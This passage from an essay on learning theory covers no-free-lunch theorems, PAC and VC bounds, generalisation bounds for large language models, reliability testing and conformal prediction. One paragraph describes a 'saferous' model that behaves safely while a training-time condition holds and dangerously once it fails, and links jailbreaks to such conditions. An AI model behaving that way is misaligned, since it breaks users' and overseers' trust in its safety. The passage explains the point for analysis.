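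Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring short programs through *Solomonoff induction*, a method Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. The setting is again a sequence of bits, but the predictor now gives a probability for each next bit. Its *log loss* on a bit is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the value that occurred. A fifty-fifty forecast has a loss of 1, a confident correct forecast has a loss near 0, and a confident wrong one has a large loss. Solomonoff induction combines the forecasts of all possible programs. A program of L bits starts with a weight of about 2^−L, and programs that forecast well gain weight as the sequence goes on.

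Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof of why such mixtures perform well:

1. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence is a weighted sum of the probabilities that the programs give to it.
2. This sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so it is at least 2^−L times the probability from any program of L bits.
3. Taking −log₂ of both sides, the mixture's total loss is at most L more than that program's total loss.

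If some program of 1,000 bits predicts well, the mixture's total loss is therefore at most about 1,000 higher than that program's, however long the sequence is. Over a billion bits, the difference averages at most about one millionth per forecast.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a suitably chosen language any preference can pass for a preference for simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring length from an "information vantage point", meaning a computer with access to all the information that the learner's designer has. *Hamlet* is long, but a computer that already stores the play can retrieve it with a short command. Their main theorem limits how much any rival predictor can outperform Solomonoff induction from this vantage point. Up to a constant, the margin is at most the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains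 and the vantage point lacks. They also show that no short program can reliably generate such information.

Under this justification, the ideal learner might predict badly, but nobody in the same position could do much better. This differs from claiming that the world is simple, and it is why the theorem does not conflict with no free lunch. If coin flips generate the sequence, nobody can do better than chance, and the mixture does not fall far behind. Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) discusses the apparent contradiction and defends Solomonoff induction as a gold standard.

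Sterkenburg argues that the approach fails to deliver a universal *method*, because Putnam's construction defeats every computable predictor. A predictor that eventually picks up every computable pattern therefore cannot itself be computable, so no one can run it. Sven Neth, in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), adds that computable approximations do not solve the problem, since they do not always converge with one another. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that their learner is incomputable and present it as an ideal for unlimited computing power. They say the evidence that modern neural networks come close to it is preliminary.

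For reliability, an even more important caveat in the paper is that its theorem holds for log loss but not for the number of wrong answers. An adversary can construct a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one to which the mixture assigns the higher probability, so that all the mixture's yes/no predictions are wrong. Either a program that always outputs 0 or one that always outputs 1 would be right at least half the time. The paper argues that such sequences are unnatural, because constructing them requires the incomputable mixture itself. That seems reasonable, but it leaves the paper without a bound on how often even an ideal learner gives a wrong answer.

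Goldblum and colleagues had offered a more empirical answer in 2024, arguing that one class of models can generalise across many domains because real datasets and machine-learning models share a low-complexity structure. There are fewer than 2^1,001 programs of at most 1,000 bits, so fewer than 2^1,001 of the 2^1,048,576 mushroom targets have such a short description. An average that weights all targets equally gives these a combined weight below one in 2^1,000,000. If the tasks people care about are mostly of this kind, Wolpert's average consists almost entirely of tasks that no one will ever pose.

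Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute the observation, but they ask what the complexity is relative to and why anyone should expect the pattern to continue. An appeal to past success is itself an inference from past problems to new ones, so the no-free-lunch argument applies to it. This objection is fair if the aim is a guarantee from first principles, but Goldblum and colleagues don't need one to explain why existing systems generalise as well as they do.

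### Do the theorems limit AI reliability?

Floridi cites a 1997 paper by Wolpert and William Macready on optimisation. An optimisation algorithm looks for an input on which some unknown function has a high value, by trying inputs one after another. All algorithms that never try the same input twice find equally good values after the same number of tries, on average over all possible functions. This setting has no training set of correct answers and no predictor that could be right or wrong, so the theorem does not directly concern error rates. The no-free-lunch theorems about learning do concern errors, but they do not support Floridi's conjecture either.

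The no-free-lunch theorems describe a learner's performance across all targets, whereas a deployed system has one specification. A learner that does better on some targets must do worse on others, but those others may never come up. For example, a learner that favours the 3.5 billion mushroom rules does badly on the overwhelming majority of the 2^1,048,576 targets, but none of those failures affects a forager if the true rule for edibility is among the 3.5 billion.

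The theorems also do not imply that error rises with breadth. In the averaging theorem, the average error on unseen inputs is 1/2 whether the domain has eight bowls of oatmeal or a million kinds of mushroom. The figures 1/8 and 1/7 in the worst-case theorem are the same for every size of domain too. That theorem applies even to a guide that asks only four yes/no questions, and so has 16 possible inputs, if it learns from seven examples or fewer. For these theorems, the only relevant difference between Floridi's reliable symbolic programs and his unreliable generative models is that people wrote the programs' rules by hand, while the models had to learn from data.

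Two parts of the no-free-lunch argument apply to real systems. The first concerns facts without a pattern. If someone assigned door codes at random, the codes a system has seen carry no information about the rest, and no inductive bias will help it guess them. Wolpert's assumption is true in this case. How often people ask about such facts is an empirical question, and a system can decline to answer when they do.

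Good behaviour in training also never logically implies good behaviour elsewhere. Ebtekar and colleagues define a response as "saferous" if it is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training and fails in use, the training data fit "be safe" and "be saferous" equally well. They suggest that most jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, work by introducing such a condition. A guarantee of safety therefore needs both training data and an assumption about the learner's bias. The example does not show that a trained system will be saferous, and a narrow system could have the same problem.

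In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) objects to defining artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any task from data. He argues that, since all learners have the same error on a uniform average, "general learning" has no meaning until someone specifies a distribution over tasks. He is right that a claim of generality should state its scope, but a task distribution is only one way to state it. A PAC guarantee is stated for a hypothesis class and holds for every distribution of inputs, the bound for Solomonoff induction is relative to a set of rival predictors and holds for every sequence, and Belot's results rank some learners above others without any distribution.

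Majumdar also has a theorem about finished agents, under the heading "No Distribution-Independent AGI". For a finite family of tasks, an agent's average score under the least favourable distribution equals its score on its worst task, because a distribution can put all its weight on that task. This equation holds for every agent, and it does not rule out one that does well on every task in the family, since that agent would have a high score under every distribution.

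## How does the data needed for a guarantee grow with the range of tasks?

No learner does well on every target, but a learner can do well on every target in a restricted set. PAC theory gives bounds on how many examples this takes, which depend on the set. Floridi cites these bounds as support for a trade-off between scope and certainty. The bounds do contain a trade-off, but it is between scope and the amount of training data needed, and some kinds of breadth require very little extra data.

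### A bound from counting rules

Suppose that the true rule for edibility belongs to a finite hypothesis class H with |H| rules, and that the learner returns any rule in H that fits all its training data. That rule could still be bad, meaning that its error is above ε. Three steps give the number of examples that makes this unlikely:

1. A bad rule labels a random mushroom correctly with probability below 1 − ε. It therefore fits m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
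2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*). H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the data is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
3. This is at most δ if m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The result holds for every input distribution. For ε = δ = 0.01, which means a 99% chance of an error of at most 1%, it gives these numbers:

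| Rules the learner considers | Number of rules | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule that uses at most 3 of the 20 questions | at most 291,840 | 1,720 |
| Fixed answers to some of 20 questions | 3^20, or 3.5 billion | 2,660 |
| Fixed answers to some of 60 questions | 3^60, or about 4 × 10^28 | 7,050 |
| Any rule that uses at most 10 of the 20 questions | about 10^313 | 72,700 |
| Every possible rule on 20 questions | 2^1,048,576 | 73 million |

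The strict mushroom learner, which drops each requirement that an edible mushroom violates, returns a rule that fits the data, so 2,660 examples are enough for it. The memorising learner also fits its data, but it could return any rule, so the bound requires about 70 times as many examples as there are possible inputs.

The formula depends on |H| only through its logarithm, so going from 20 questions to 60 takes just 4,400 more examples, even though it multiplies the number of possible inputs by about a trillion. Broadening the range of targets takes far more examples, as in the last row, where the 20 questions stay the same but the rule can be anything.

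The formula also covers a system with many tasks. Suppose a guide serves 1,000 regions, and the region is part of the input. If each region has its own rule from the 3.5 billion, unrelated to the others, ln|H| is 1,000 times as large and about 2.2 million examples suffice, or 2,200 per region. If the same rule holds everywhere, 2,660 examples suffice in total. The number of examples needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of *unrelated* tasks. The 1% error is an average over regions, so if all regions are equally common, the guide could be wrong about every mushroom in ten of them. Keeping the error below 1% in every region takes about 3.35 million examples, split equally among the regions.

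### VC dimension

Counting rules does not work for infinite classes, such as the class of rules "edible exactly when the cap is narrower than t centimetres", where t can be any positive number. There are infinitely many of these rules, but they are very similar to each other, and VC dimension accounts for this similarity. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its rules can label that set in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. The cap rules have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single mushroom but no pair, because no value of t makes the wider cap edible and the narrower one inedible.

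The 3.5 billion mushroom rules have a VC dimension of 20. They shatter a set of twenty mushrooms that each have a "yes" to a single, different question. For any chosen group, the rule that requires a "no" to every question where one of the other mushrooms has a "yes" makes the group edible and the rest inedible. The rules can't shatter a set of 21, because each mushroom would need a requirement that it alone violates. With only 20 questions, two of these requirements would concern the same question. They can't be identical, since each mushroom must meet the other's requirement, and they can't be opposite, since a third mushroom must meet both.

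The number of parameters is a poor guide to VC dimension. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, gives the standard example of sine curves, sin(αx). They have one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite because a curve that oscillates fast enough can fit any labels on suitably chosen points.

If a class of VC dimension d contains a rule that is exactly right, the best expected error that a learner can guarantee for all distributions is proportional to d/n, where n is the number of examples. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, call this the fundamental result of PAC theory. The lower half follows from the same coin-flip argument as the worst-case no-free-lunch theorem, with a distribution that makes all but one of the inputs rare:

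1. Take d inputs that the class shatters. Give one of them probability 1 − 8ε, and divide the remaining 8ε equally among the other d − 1. Choose the labels by coin flips.
2. A learner with at most (d − 1)/(16ε) examples receives, on average, at most (d − 1)/2 examples of the rare inputs. At least half of the rare inputs therefore remain unseen on average.
3. The learner is wrong on each unseen input with probability 1/2, so its expected error is at least 8ε × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2ε.

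A learner with an expected error of 2% does not meet the PAC guarantee for ε = δ = 0.01. The number of examples needed is therefore between about 120 and 2,660 for the class of 3.5 billion rules, and between 6.6 million and 73 million for the class of all rules.

Often no rule in the class is exactly right, because the labels are noisy or the class is too narrow. The learner then aims for an error within ε of the best rule in the class, and Sterkenburg gives upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed, both proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². The learner needs many more examples because it has to estimate error rates precisely enough to tell a rule with 10% errors from one with 11%. For the 3.5 billion rules, the textbook bound rises from 2,660 examples to about 545,000, and halving ε now quadruples the requirement.

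If a hypothesis class has infinite VC dimension, no number of examples is enough for a PAC guarantee. For any sample size, the class shatters some set twice as large, and the no-free-lunch argument applies to that set.

### Guarantees without a fixed sample size

A PAC guarantee uses one sample size for every target in the class. Learners can handle richer classes if the sample size may depend on the target. *Structural risk minimisation*, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in the 1970s, arranges the rules in a series of growing classes and balances a rule's fit to the data against the size of its class. In a simple version for mushrooms, the learner returns a rule that fits all the data with as few questions as possible.

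This learner can return any of the 2^1,048,576 rules, yet it needs only 1,720 examples if three questions settle whether a mushroom is edible. It needs 72,700 if it takes ten questions and 73 million if it takes all twenty. Nobody knows beforehand which case applies, but the user can tell more after training. If some three-question rule fits 2,030 examples, the user can be 99% confident, in the PAC sense, that its error is at most 1%. About 300 of those examples are needed because the number of questions was not fixed in advance. If the labels had no pattern, a rule that fits 2,000 different mushrooms would almost certainly need at least eleven questions, and the same calculation would only limit the error to 72%, which is worse than the 50% expected from coin flipping. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a learner of this type will not underfit, but it avoids overfitting only if its order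 of preference suits the problem.

Bousquet and colleagues go further and let the sample size depend on the input distribution too. They fix a distribution and ask how fast the error falls as the learner receives more examples from it. Leaving aside trivial classes with fewer than three rules, they prove that only three answers are possible:

- **Exponentially fast.** Every finite class is of this kind. On a fixed distribution, some imperfect rule has the smallest error above zero, say ε₀, and the probability that any imperfect rule fits all n examples is at most |H|(1 − ε₀)^n.
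- **In proportion to 1/n.** The cap-width rules are an example.
- **Arbitrarily slowly.** The class of all functions on the real numbers (with a technical restriction) is an example. Some learner's error goes to zero on every distribution. But for any learner and any schedule for reaching zero, however slow, there is a distribution on which the error exceeds the schedule infinitely often.

A class with infinite VC dimension can belong to the fastest group. For example, suppose a library has a shelf with k books for every whole number k, and the class has one rule for each possible set of books on a single shelf, which marks only those books. The class shatters every shelf, so its VC dimension is infinite. But once the learner has seen one marked book, only the rules for that book's shelf remain possible, and there are finitely many of them.

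Two games determine how fast a learner's error falls as the number of examples, n, grows. In each round of the first game, an adversary names an input and the learner predicts its label. The adversary then declares the prediction wrong, which it can do only if some rule in the class still fits all the labels so far. In the second game, the adversary names one input in the first round, two in the second, and so on, and the learner only has to name one combination of labels that will not occur. If the adversary can't keep the first game going forever, the rate is exponential. If it can play forever in the first game but not in the second, the rate is 1/n. If it can play forever in both, the rate is arbitrarily slow.

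Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, extend the theory to noisy data and find that the error approaches that of the best rule in the class at one of four rates. The rate is still exponential for finite classes. For infinite classes, it is just short of exponential, faster than 1/√n (where n is the number of training examples), or arbitrarily slow.

These rates describe the long run and leave out constants that can be enormous. The class of all mushroom rules is finite, so its rate is exponential. But if all inputs are equally likely, the memorising learner needs about a million examples to cut its expected error by 63%, and another million to cut the remaining error by 63%.

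### Do PAC bounds imply a trade-off?

The lower bound above can be rearranged to look like Floridi's inequality. A learner that keeps its expected error below 2ε on every distribution must satisfy

(d − 1) × (1/ε) < 16m.

Here d, the VC dimension, measures breadth over targets, and 1/ε measures precision. For a fixed amount of data, raising one lowers the limit on the other. But the right-hand side is a multiple of m, the number of examples, so both can rise with more data. Four times as much data leaves room for twice the VC dimension and half the error.

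A broader class of rules needs more data to reach a given error, but even for a narrow class no finite sample can guarantee zero error, because it can miss a rare input. If a class contains only two rules, which differ on a single mushroom, a sample of m examples misses that mushroom with probability (1 − p)^m, where p is how often it turns up.

The lower bound also concerns the worst distribution, which the proof constructs for each sample size. If all 1,048,576 mushroom inputs are equally likely, the memorising learner needs 4.8 million examples to reach an expected error of 1%. In a wood with only 100 equally common kinds, it needs about 460. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, develop this point with Rényi entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. When N outcomes are equally likely, the exponential of the entropy is N. They show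 that, without assumptions about the target, successful learning needs a number of examples on the order of this exponential. They also prove an upper bound on overfitting that depends on the entropy, not on the model's size.

The upper bounds only give an amount of data that is enough. A richer class has a weaker upper bound, but its learner does not necessarily make more errors. For example, the learner that prefers rules that use few questions chooses from the same 2^1,048,576 rules as the memorising learner, yet it learns a three-question target from 1,720 examples.

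A class can also be too narrow. Suppose a mushroom is edible exactly when questions 1 and 2 have the same answer, and all inputs are equally likely. The best of the 3.5 billion rules requires a "yes" to both questions. It rejects every edible mushroom with two "no" answers, so its error is 25%, and more data will not reduce it. The broader learner gets below 1%. Sterkenburg splits a learner's error into the *approximation error*, which is the error of the best rule in the class, and the *estimation error*, which is how much worse the learner's chosen rule is. Widening the class can only lower the approximation error, but it may raise the estimation error.

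The narrow learner in this example has an error close to 25% on both the training data and new data, so its *generalisation gap*, the difference between the two errors, is almost zero. A bound based on the number of rules in the class, or on its VC dimension, limits this gap. To limit the error on new data itself, one also needs to know the training error or assume that some rule in the class is right.

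### Bounds for large neural networks

Neural networks have so many parameters that the classical bounds usually don't limit their error at all. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) calls such bounds vacuous because they offer no real predictive power. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found experimentally that ordinary deep networks can fit randomly labelled training data. Networks this flexible can also represent rules that fit the training data perfectly but fail on all other data, so a bound that must hold for every rule they can represent is useless.

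Researchers hoped to repair this by considering only the networks that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) showed in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that this can also fail. *Uniform convergence* means that the training error is close to the true error for every rule in a set at once. They constructed examples in which every network that training produces has a test error below a small ε, yet uniform convergence over just these networks cannot guarantee a test error below 1 − ε.

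A toy example with mushrooms shows how this is possible. The set of predictors contains every one that is wrong on exactly 1,000 of the 1,048,576 equally likely mushrooms, so each has an error below 0.1%. But for any training set of 1,000 different mushrooms, one of these predictors is wrong on all of them and has a training error of 100%. The largest gap between training error and true error is therefore above 99.9%, even though every predictor is very accurate.

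This is consistent with the theorem that a class is PAC learnable only if it has uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem is about learning under every distribution, while the generalisation mystery concerns one training method on one distribution. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), notes that the negative results do not cover training with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

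A more successful approach gives some rules more weight than others before the data arrive. Let P(h) be the weight of rule h, with all weights adding up to at most 1. The union bound then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all rules at once,

error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)].

The second term limits the generalisation gap. If P gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 × C for a model h that compresses to C bits. A network with billions of parameters can therefore have a useful guarantee if its compressed size is small relative to the number of training examples.

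Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used this idea to produce the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, which predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word). They bounded the model's average log loss per token, in bits, and how often its top guess is wrong. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, extended the method to LLaMA2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, stored at two bits per parameter.

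| Model | Bound in bits (random guessing) | Bound on wrong top guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, ordinary training | 70.76 (15.62) | 100% |
| GPT-2, 124 million, trained in compressed form | 12.12 (15.62) | 96.41% |
| GPT-2 type, 849 million, trained in compressed form | 12.01 (15.62) | 96.51% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion, two bits per parameter | 4.28 (14.97) | 47.50% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion, two bits per parameter | 4.51 (14.97) | 47.85% |
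| LLaMA2, 70 billion, two bits per parameter | 6.39 (14.97) | 58.26% |

The first two rows show that a bad bound implies little about performance. On documents held out from training, the ordinary GPT-2 model had a loss of 4.35 bits, although its bound was 70.76. The compressed model had a better bound but a higher loss of 10.53 bits, and it often wrote ungrammatical text.

The LLaMA2 bounds look much stronger, partly because their scope is narrower. The 2023 bounds treat each document as one example and apply to new documents from the same source. The 2024 bounds treat each token as an example, which makes m far larger, about 1.2 trillion, but they apply only to new draws of the next token in contexts that occurred in the data.

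Most of the 47.50% bound for the 7-billion model comes from errors on the data used to compute it. These account for about 41%, while the second term of the formula, which covers the generalisation gap, adds roughly 6 percentage points at two bits per parameter. For the 70-billion model the second term is about 20 points, so its bound is worse even though its measured error is lower. The errors counted are wrong next-token guesses, which are mostly harmless because a sentence can continue in many acceptable ways, so the bound does not limit how often a model gives false answers.

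*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bounds on how many internal features a model uses instead of how many parameters it has. It reports bounds of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, where random guessing gives 15.62, and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, where guessing gives 17.97. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the GPT-2 bound became vacuous. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) argues that larger models have better guarantees when the training data grows with the model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies such bounds to models trained on tasks where a program can check the answer.

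Lotfi and colleagues (2024) also tested which kinds of knowledge survive compression. They trained GPT-2 models on number sequences, some generated by short programs and others random, and then stored the models' parameters with less and less precision. The models lost the random sequences much faster than the structured ones. Random sequences take more information to store because no short program generates them, so each number has to be encoded separately.

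## Can a low average error be turned into a guarantee for every input?

The bounds for language models in the previous section are weak mainly because they have to allow for the size of the model. Testing the finished predictor on fresh inputs instead gives a bound on its average error that doesn't depend on its internals. A guarantee for a particular input is harder to get, because it requires either enough tests to cover every input or a known relationship between inputs.

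### The rule of three

Suppose a tester picks n mushrooms at random from a wood and the guide labels all of them correctly. If the guide's true error rate in that wood is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. So after n independent trials without a failure, the error rate is below 3/n at 95% confidence, which is known as the *rule of three*. For 300 mushrooms, the bound is 1%.

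The 95% measures how reliably the test rejects a bad guide, not how accurate the guide is. A guide with an error rate of 1% or more would fail a test of 300 mushrooms more than 95% of the time.

For a single fixed rule, the ln|H| term in the previous section's counting bound is zero, which leaves ln(1/δ)/ε. Showing with 99% confidence that the rule's error is at most 1% therefore takes about 460 tests without an error, compared with 2,660 training examples for a learner that chooses among 3.5 billion rules. The number of tests is the same for a pocket calculator and a chatbot with a trillion parameters. A system that handles a broader range of inputs doesn't need more tests, as long as the tester can draw inputs from the right distribution and knows the correct answers.

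The tester also has to choose the predictor before the test. If a developer runs 1,000 versions of the guide on the same n mushrooms and releases one that passes, the union bound raises the limit from 3/n to about 9.9/n. The result holds only for inputs from the tested distribution, so a test with no errors on mushrooms from a wood gives no bound for mushrooms from a meadow.

### Failures too rare to test for

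A bound of 3/n is useful when an error rate of 1% is acceptable, but some systems must fail far less often. Two papers from 1993 set out how much testing those systems would need: Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over its 30-year life. By the rule of three, with hours in place of trials, supporting the requirement takes three billion hours of operation without a failure. That would take one copy of the system about 340,000 years, or 1,000 copies running in parallel about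 340 years.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, so a test that runs until the first failure takes 1,141,550 years on average with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They note that such equipment is usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar figure by asking what an observer should believe. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees the system run for t hours without failing, the odds are even that it will run for another t hours without failing. The observer therefore needs to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more. An observer who wants even odds of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe from the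 start that the system can run that long.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't get around the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. For a system that receives ten inputs a second, their one-in-a-billion requirement allows a failure rate of only 2.78 × 10^−15 per input. If the trend continued, the programmers would need to remove 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that remain late in the process rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the tester cannot simply carry over the failure-free hours from before the fix.

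Engineers sometimes run two separately written programs side by side, hoping that they won't fail together. If each fails on one input in 100,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on only one input in ten billion. But some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, and that each program fails on 1% of the hard inputs and on none of the rest. Each still fails on one input in 100,000, yet both fail together on one in ten million, a thousand times as often as independence would imply. Littlewood and Strigini give this variation in difficulty as one reason why experiments with separately written programs found a smaller improvement than independence predicts. (The majority vote that raised Floridi's certainty earlier avoided the problem by assumption, since that system was right with probability at least 0.7 on every single question.)

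None of this shows that very reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in 1990. Operators knew the switches were this reliable because they had run very many copies for a long time. They could not have been as confident before the switches went into use. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the international safety standard IEC 61508 contains a similar warning about demonstrating very high reliability by testing.

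The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. To show at 95% confidence that a fleet has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, its operator needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. If one occurs, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles. Strictly, the same version of the software has to drive all those miles, on roads like the ones where it will be used.

The amount of testing needed in these examples depends on how rarely the system may fail and how many inputs it receives, not on the range of possible inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate the test time for systems where each test takes a tenth of a second and the permitted failure probability is again one in a billion over ten hours. The test takes over a million years if the system receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days if it receives one a month.

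### One wrong answer on FrontierMath

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a small set of research-level mathematics problems that the organisation Epoch AI maintains for testing AI systems. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its model of that name, OpenAI reports a score of 97.6% on the current version but doesn't give the number of problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the set has 43 problems, two of which are public, and Epoch's own scores normally use only the 41 private ones. A score of 40 out of 41 rounds to 97.6%, whereas 42 out of 43 rounds to 97.7%. Two other scores in OpenAI's table, 87.8% and 73.2%, also match whole numbers out of 41 but not out of 43. Astra therefore probably missed one of the 41 problems.

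With one failure, the rule of three needs a small extension. If the true error rate is p, the probability of at most one failure in 41 independent trials is

(1 − p)^41 + 41p(1 − p)^40.

This falls to 5% when p is about 11%, so a model that fails on one such problem in nine would do at least this well about one time in twenty. Counting 42 out of 43 instead gives almost the same bound. The score is good evidence that Astra solves most problems of this kind, but it can't distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 10%.

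The Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) says that Astra has since solved the last remaining Tier 4 problem. This success is not a fresh random trial, because people had singled out the problem for being unsolved. Even a perfect score on the first attempt at all 41 problems would only lower the bound to 7%.

The problems are not a random sample from some larger population, which all of these figures require. Mathematicians wrote them to be exceptionally difficult and to have answers that a program can check. OpenAI's scores are also the best that each model achieved at any effort setting, which is a mild form of the selection that raised the bound for 1,000 versions of the mushroom guide. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, in the previous version, this part consisted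 of 28 of the 48 scored problems and their solutions.

The answer key is another source of uncertainty. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 of the original 50. A test can only measure how often a system agrees with the key, so it cannot establish that the system's error rate is well below the key's own.

### From the average to a single input

Epoch's test of an older model, GPT-5 Pro, shows that an average score may be a poor guide to whether a model will solve a particular problem. The model attempted the 48 problems twice, in two different setups. It solved six each time, but only four of them were the same.

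If a system always gives the same answer to the same input and its average error is at most ε, its error on a group that makes up a share g of the inputs can still be as high as ε/g. The bound on the average rules out an error on a single input with probability q only if ε is smaller than q.

If all 1,048,576 mushroom inputs are equally likely, the tester must show that the error rate is below one in 1,048,576 to rule out a single wrong label. At 95% confidence, this takes about 3.1 million random tests without an error. Testing every input once would take about a third as many tests and give certainty.

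A high average accuracy is no sign that a system violates Floridi's trade-off, because a deterministic system with even one wrong answer satisfies his inequality at any scope. Floridi cautions that one should suspect a violation when a benchmark shows both broad competence and near-perfect accuracy. He argues that either the tasks are narrower than they appear, or the accuracy is unproven and, as he rightly says, might not hold in the worst case.

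Some tasks have a structure that does turn a good average into reliability on every input. Suppose the correct output is the input multiplied by a fixed secret number, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime, and a program gets 99% of inputs right. A user who wants the answer for a particular x can do the following:

1. Pick a random number r.
2. Ask the program for the answers to x + r and to r.
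3. Subtract the second answer from the first.

Taken separately, x + r and r are both uniformly random, so each answer is wrong with probability 1%, and both are right with probability at least 98%. When both are right, subtracting the answer for r from the answer for x + r gives the correct answer for x, even if the program always gets x wrong. The user can repeat this eleven times with new random numbers and take the majority, which is wrong less than once in ten million. This works for every x, but only because the user knows in advance how the answers to different inputs are related. Nobody knows such a rule for mushrooms, where the label of one kind doesn't follow from the labels of two randomly chosen others.

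### A range for each patient

Statisticians have studied the same gap for predictions of numbers. Their standard tool is *conformal prediction*, which puts a range around the output of any model. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who tells patients how far their blood pressure will drop after a treatment. The simplest version of the method needs only past patients whose results are known:

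1. Fit a model on some of the patients.
2. Apply the model to the other patients, say 99 of them, and record how far off each prediction is.
3. Sort these 99 errors and take the 95th smallest.
4. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus that amount.

If the new patient comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the range contains the true value. Statisticians call this probability *coverage*, a different use of the word from the share of inputs that a system answers. The argument works for every distribution and every model, since a bad model produces wider ranges.

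The 95% is again an average over patients. As Barber and colleagues point out, the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for everyone else. A patient would prefer a 95% guarantee for people with their exact age, history and symptoms. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that when the features vary continuously, any method that offers this guarantee for every distribution must return ranges with an infinite expected width, which makes it useless in practice.

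A rough version of the argument starts with a neighbourhood around one exact combination of features, so small that the training data almost certainly contain nobody in it. Imagine a second world that differs from the real one only inside this neighbourhood, where everyone's blood pressure drops by some other amount y. The training data would almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the method would give a patient in the neighbourhood the same range. In the imaginary world, that range must contain y with probability 95%, so in the real world it must contain y with almost the same probability. Since y could be any number, the range must contain each possible number with a probability of about 95%, and only ranges of infinite expected width can do that.

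This is close to the no-free-lunch argument, in which the label of an unseen mushroom could be anything. It also fails in a similar case, because the theorem excludes inputs that recur with positive probability. A mycologist who wants to predict a mushroom's weight from its twenty answers can run the conformal method separately for each of the 1,048,576 sets of answers. She needs at least 19 weighed mushrooms per set, or nearly 20 million in total, for the method to return a finite range at the 95% level for every set.

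Guarantees for groups are easier to get. Suppose the doctor wants ranges that are right at least 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. She can run the method at 99.5% instead of 95%. The ranges then miss at most 0.5% of all patients, and even if all the misses fall within one such group, they affect at most 5% of it. However, the ranges become much wider for everyone. Barber and colleagues prove that if the guarantee has to hold for every group of that size, no method does essentially better. This requirement is demanding because it covers even groups of patients who have nothing in common except that the predictions are bad for them.

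A patient mostly cares about people similar to themselves, so it would help if the doctor asked for a guarantee only for groups of patients with similar features. Barber and colleagues construct a method for restricted collections of groups and show that the width of the ranges depends on the collection's VC dimension. VC dimension, which earlier measured the variety of rules that a learner considers, here measures the variety of groups that the guarantee covers.

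Another approach is to assume something about the distribution. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes a method by Zhang and Candès that comes close to a guarantee for each individual. The method assumes that the scores that measure the model's errors follow a mixture of simpler distributions.

### Small changes to an input

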